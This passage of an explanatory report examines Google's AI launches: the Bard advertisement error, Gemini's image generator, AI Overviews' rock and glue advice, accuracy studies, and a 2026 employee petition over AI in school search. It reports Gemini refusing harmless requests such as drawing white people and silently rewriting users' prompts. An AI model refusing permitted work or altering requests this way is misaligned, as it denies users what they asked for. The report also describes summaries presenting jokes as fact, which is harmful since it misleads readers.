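Executives, lawyers and publicists had all approved the example, according to Dave and Pardes's 2025 feature, so another approval of the same kind might not have helped. Google needed someone to check each claim against a reliable source, which would have taken a few minutes. RESIN had already warned that chatbots could give false information, but a review of Bard as a product would not necessarily have covered the wording of an advertisement.

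Google had a single answer to check and chose to publish it, so the executives' argument that testing cannot remove every error does not excuse this one. The company-wide test of Bard came after the advertisement, too late to catch the mistake.

### Gemini's image generator

A year later, testers of Gemini's image generator feared that it would produce racist pictures. Image generators learn from pictures and captions and tend to repeat the stereotypes in them, as Google's early prototype had done. Dave and Pardes reported that testers asked for more time and for a block on images of people. Google released the tool in February 2024 with the ability to generate images of people.

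It then failed in the opposite way. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era or America's Founding Fathers received racially diverse groups, and the chatbot often refused to draw white people at all. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) blamed two faults in how the company had tuned the tool's behavior. He explained that Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

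The errors arose partly because Gemini rewrote users' requests to make the images more diverse, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* (2024). This was harmless and probably suited a global audience when someone asked for a person walking a dog, but it produced a historical error when someone asked for a German soldier of the 1930s. OpenAI's ChatGPT had also been editing image requests to add variety.

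Testers might have missed this fault even with more time if they had kept testing only for the one they feared. They could have spent another month asking for pictures of doctors, criminals and chief executives, and counting how often each race appeared. The setting that caused the trouble would have scored well, because it added variety to every request. Extra time would have helped only if testers had also asked for pictures of Vikings or popes.

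Brin's complaint about a lack of thorough testing fits this if by "thorough" he meant broad as well as long. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as adding that the pictures upset many people "for good reasons." Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, which Google's staff "probably weren't given resources to do correctly in the time available." Willner was judging from outside the company, but his guess is consistent with the testers' request for more time.

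The block on images of people that the testers asked for would have prevented this failure, even though they had expected a different one. It would also have stopped users from making pictures of football players or dog walkers, two of the ordinary uses that Raghavan mentioned, but Google ended up imposing that restriction anyway when it switched off images of people for about six months. This case therefore supports the employees more strongly than the other two.

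Much of the public criticism had little to do with review. Elon Musk, who owned the rival AI company xAI, accused Google of building racism against white people into its products. Platformer reported that House Republicans shared a New York Post cover story about the pictures with the caption "Joe Biden's America." The attacks also harmed a Google employee, according to Dave and Pardes. Many of these critics objected to Google trying to correct stereotypes at all. Platformer itself advised loosening some of the restrictions on chatbots and being more open about their biases. These critics thought the product was too cautious, whereas the testers objected that Google had not been careful enough in launching it.

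Google promised extensive testing before bringing the feature back. It also added 15 safety roles and adopted principles for the chatbot under the phrase "Gemini is what you make it." The new roles suggest that Google thought it had too few people on the problem. The principles put the user's request first, which addresses the historical errors, because someone who asks for a German soldier of the 1930s should get one. They help less with the testers' original worry, because a user who asks only for a picture of a criminal leaves the person's race up to the model.

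### AI Overviews and the rock diet

To create an AI Overview, Google runs an ordinary search, and a language model summarizes relevant pages and links to them. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, explained in a May 2024 company blog post how this had produced advice to eat rocks. Almost nobody had ever asked how many rocks to eat, so few pages covered the subject. One was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. The model presented the joke as advice and linked to the page.

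Platformer confirmed that Google was recommending eating one to three rocks a day. That advice came from an article in The Onion. The suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on pizza came from a joke someone had posted on a discussion forum. Other summaries suggested cooking spaghetti with gasoline or stated that only 17 American presidents had been white.

Reid argued that AI Overviews generally do not "hallucinate" as other language model products do, because they show only information that top search results support. She wrote that errors usually come from misinterpretation of the query or the page, or from a lack of good material. The distinction is useful to engineers, since a better language model might not fix a bad source, but it matters less to readers, who see a false statement presented as fact either way.

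Google said it had tested the feature extensively by trying to provoke bad answers, running samples of typical queries and testing it on a share of live search traffic. None of these tests was likely to include a question about eating rocks, so the executives' case is strong on this example. Google spokesperson Meghann Farnsworth said at the time that the mistakes came from "generally very uncommon queries."

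But employees had warned about the summaries before the release, Dave and Pardes reported, and some failures came from ordinary questions. Platformer pointed out that people often ask about the presidents or about cheese sliding off pizza, and that the old search engine had handled such questions well. Testers also could have given the system a few dozen satirical articles and forum jokes to see whether it took them literally, without having to guess the exact question about rocks. Platformer suggested starting with a few narrow categories of search. That would have limited the harm from errors nobody had predicted.

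Google's fixes went partly in that direction. Reid said Google had made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire and forum posts, and limits on which searches trigger a summary. Google could have set some of those limits before the launch.

Some of the worst examples were fake. Reid wrote that widely shared screenshots about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars showed answers Google never gave. The fakes make the number of viral screenshots useless as a measure of how often Google was wrong. Platformer thought the fakes were irrelevant, because people believed them only after Google really had recommended eating rocks. 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* (2024) dismissed Reid's post as "damage control" that blamed users and the media and made large claims without evidence.

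### How often AI Overviews are wrong

In one of those claims, Google said it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. Google counted a violation when the summary was potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules. A summary that gives the wrong opening year for a museum would not count, because it breaks none of those rules.

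Suppose AI Overviews appear on 7 million different queries, and 700,000 of the summaries contain a factual mistake. If only one of those mistakes is dangerous enough to break Google's rules, the error rate is 10 percent, but the violation rate is one in 7 million. The violation rate includes only the violations that Google found, and it counts each query once, however many people type it, so a dangerous answer shown to a million people would still be a single violation.

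Reid also wrote that the summaries were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts that Google already displayed above its results, but gave no accuracy rate for either. Outsiders have since produced several estimates. The New York Times figure of about 90 percent came from the AI company Oumi, which put 4,326 questions from the standard SimpleQA test to Google. Oumi found that 85 percent of AI Overviews were correct in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer Gemini model. Over the same months the answers became harder to check, as the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

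Google said the study had "serious holes." SimpleQA contains some wrong answers, and its questions are harder than most searches because its makers kept only those that at least one AI model had answered incorrectly. Oumi also checked the answers with an AI model, which can make mistakes. These are fair objections to treating 9 percent as the error rate for everyday searches. They cast less doubt on the improvement, since Oumi used the same test both times.

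Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used more natural searches. From March 13 to April 21, 2026, they entered 55,393 queries that were trending on Google and collected 7,583 summaries. They split these into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each with the pages Google cited. The pages did not support 11 percent of the claims. In most of these cases no cited page mentioned the point, but for 2.7 percent of all claims a cited page contradicted it.

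The 11 percent figure could be too high. The researchers did not read social media pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5 percent. Some weather forecasts had also changed between the summary and the check. On the other hand, a claim can match its source and still be false. The advice to eat rocks would have passed this test, because the cited page recommended it. Xu and colleagues concluded that AI Overviews work better than critics often claim but worse than Google's public statements suggest.

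The newest results concern health, where mistakes can do the most damage. After auditing 1,508 real queries about babies and pregnancy, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) called for stronger quality controls in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. In September, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google for *Does the Citation Matter?* and graded the summaries against checklists written by doctors. The summaries earned 54 percent of the points available for accuracy and lost most of the rest by leaving things out, not by making false statements.

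For 2,065 of the summaries, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. About 22 percent of these summaries contained such a claim. Yet of the summaries checked for factual errors in general, 93 percent passed. As with Google's figure of one in 7 million, the result depends heavily on what the checker looks for.

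The health questions came from a collection designed to test chatbots, and they averaged 44 words, far longer than a normal search. A language model graded the summaries, though it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. For emergencies, the summaries sent people to care with the right urgency 95 percent of the time. But Agnoli and colleagues found that Google showed a summary for 96 percent of the questions, and that the riskiest questions were the most likely to get one with no sources. They urged Google to turn the feature off for questions that are too complex or risky.

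In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). The next month Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, called AI Overviews and AI Mode an "Unacceptable Risk" for children. Its researchers had run more than 2,600 searches from child accounts with Google's explicit-results filter on, and reported inaccurate answers, instructions for making deepfakes and poor handling of mental health crises (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*). Google disputed the report. A risk rating like this shows that harmful answers can reach children, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

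### The petition over search in schools

In November 2026 the dispute spread to schools. Several American school districts, including New York City's, had banned or suspended students' use of generative AI. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told The New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated," so students at schools that banned AI would see a message saying Search was unavailable. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using its monopoly power to force AI into public schools. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) reported similar complaints from other critics.

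The Alphabet Workers Union answered with a petition called "Let Students Search," which asked Google to let schools switch off the AI features in Search. Yildirim (2026) reported in *Google Employees Petition to Let Schools Use Search Without AI* that more than 500 Google workers had signed by November 19. Carrillo and Schmitz (2026) reported in *Google employees protest AI in schools policy* that by November 21 the number had passed 550, and parents and educators had protested outside Google offices in six cities.

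Like the testers who wanted no images of people, the signers asked Google to let part of a product go unused rather than review it for longer. This protects students even from errors that nobody has found yet. The signers also had a commercial argument. Rob Rose, a software engineer on Google's education team, said such decisions "erode the trust schools place in Google," and the union warned that lost business could cost jobs. New York, Los Angeles and Chicago were considering other search engines.

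The union also thought poor reporting had made Google look as if it were punishing schools for not using AI. Google said that from early 2027 schools would be able to turn Search, the Gemini chatbot and Gemini Notebook on or off separately, so a school could ban the chatbot and keep Search. But Yildirim noted that in saying this, Google did not explain what would happen to the AI features inside Search, which were the subject of the petition. Merod (2026) reported in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* that by December 1 opposition was growing among district leaders and policymakers.
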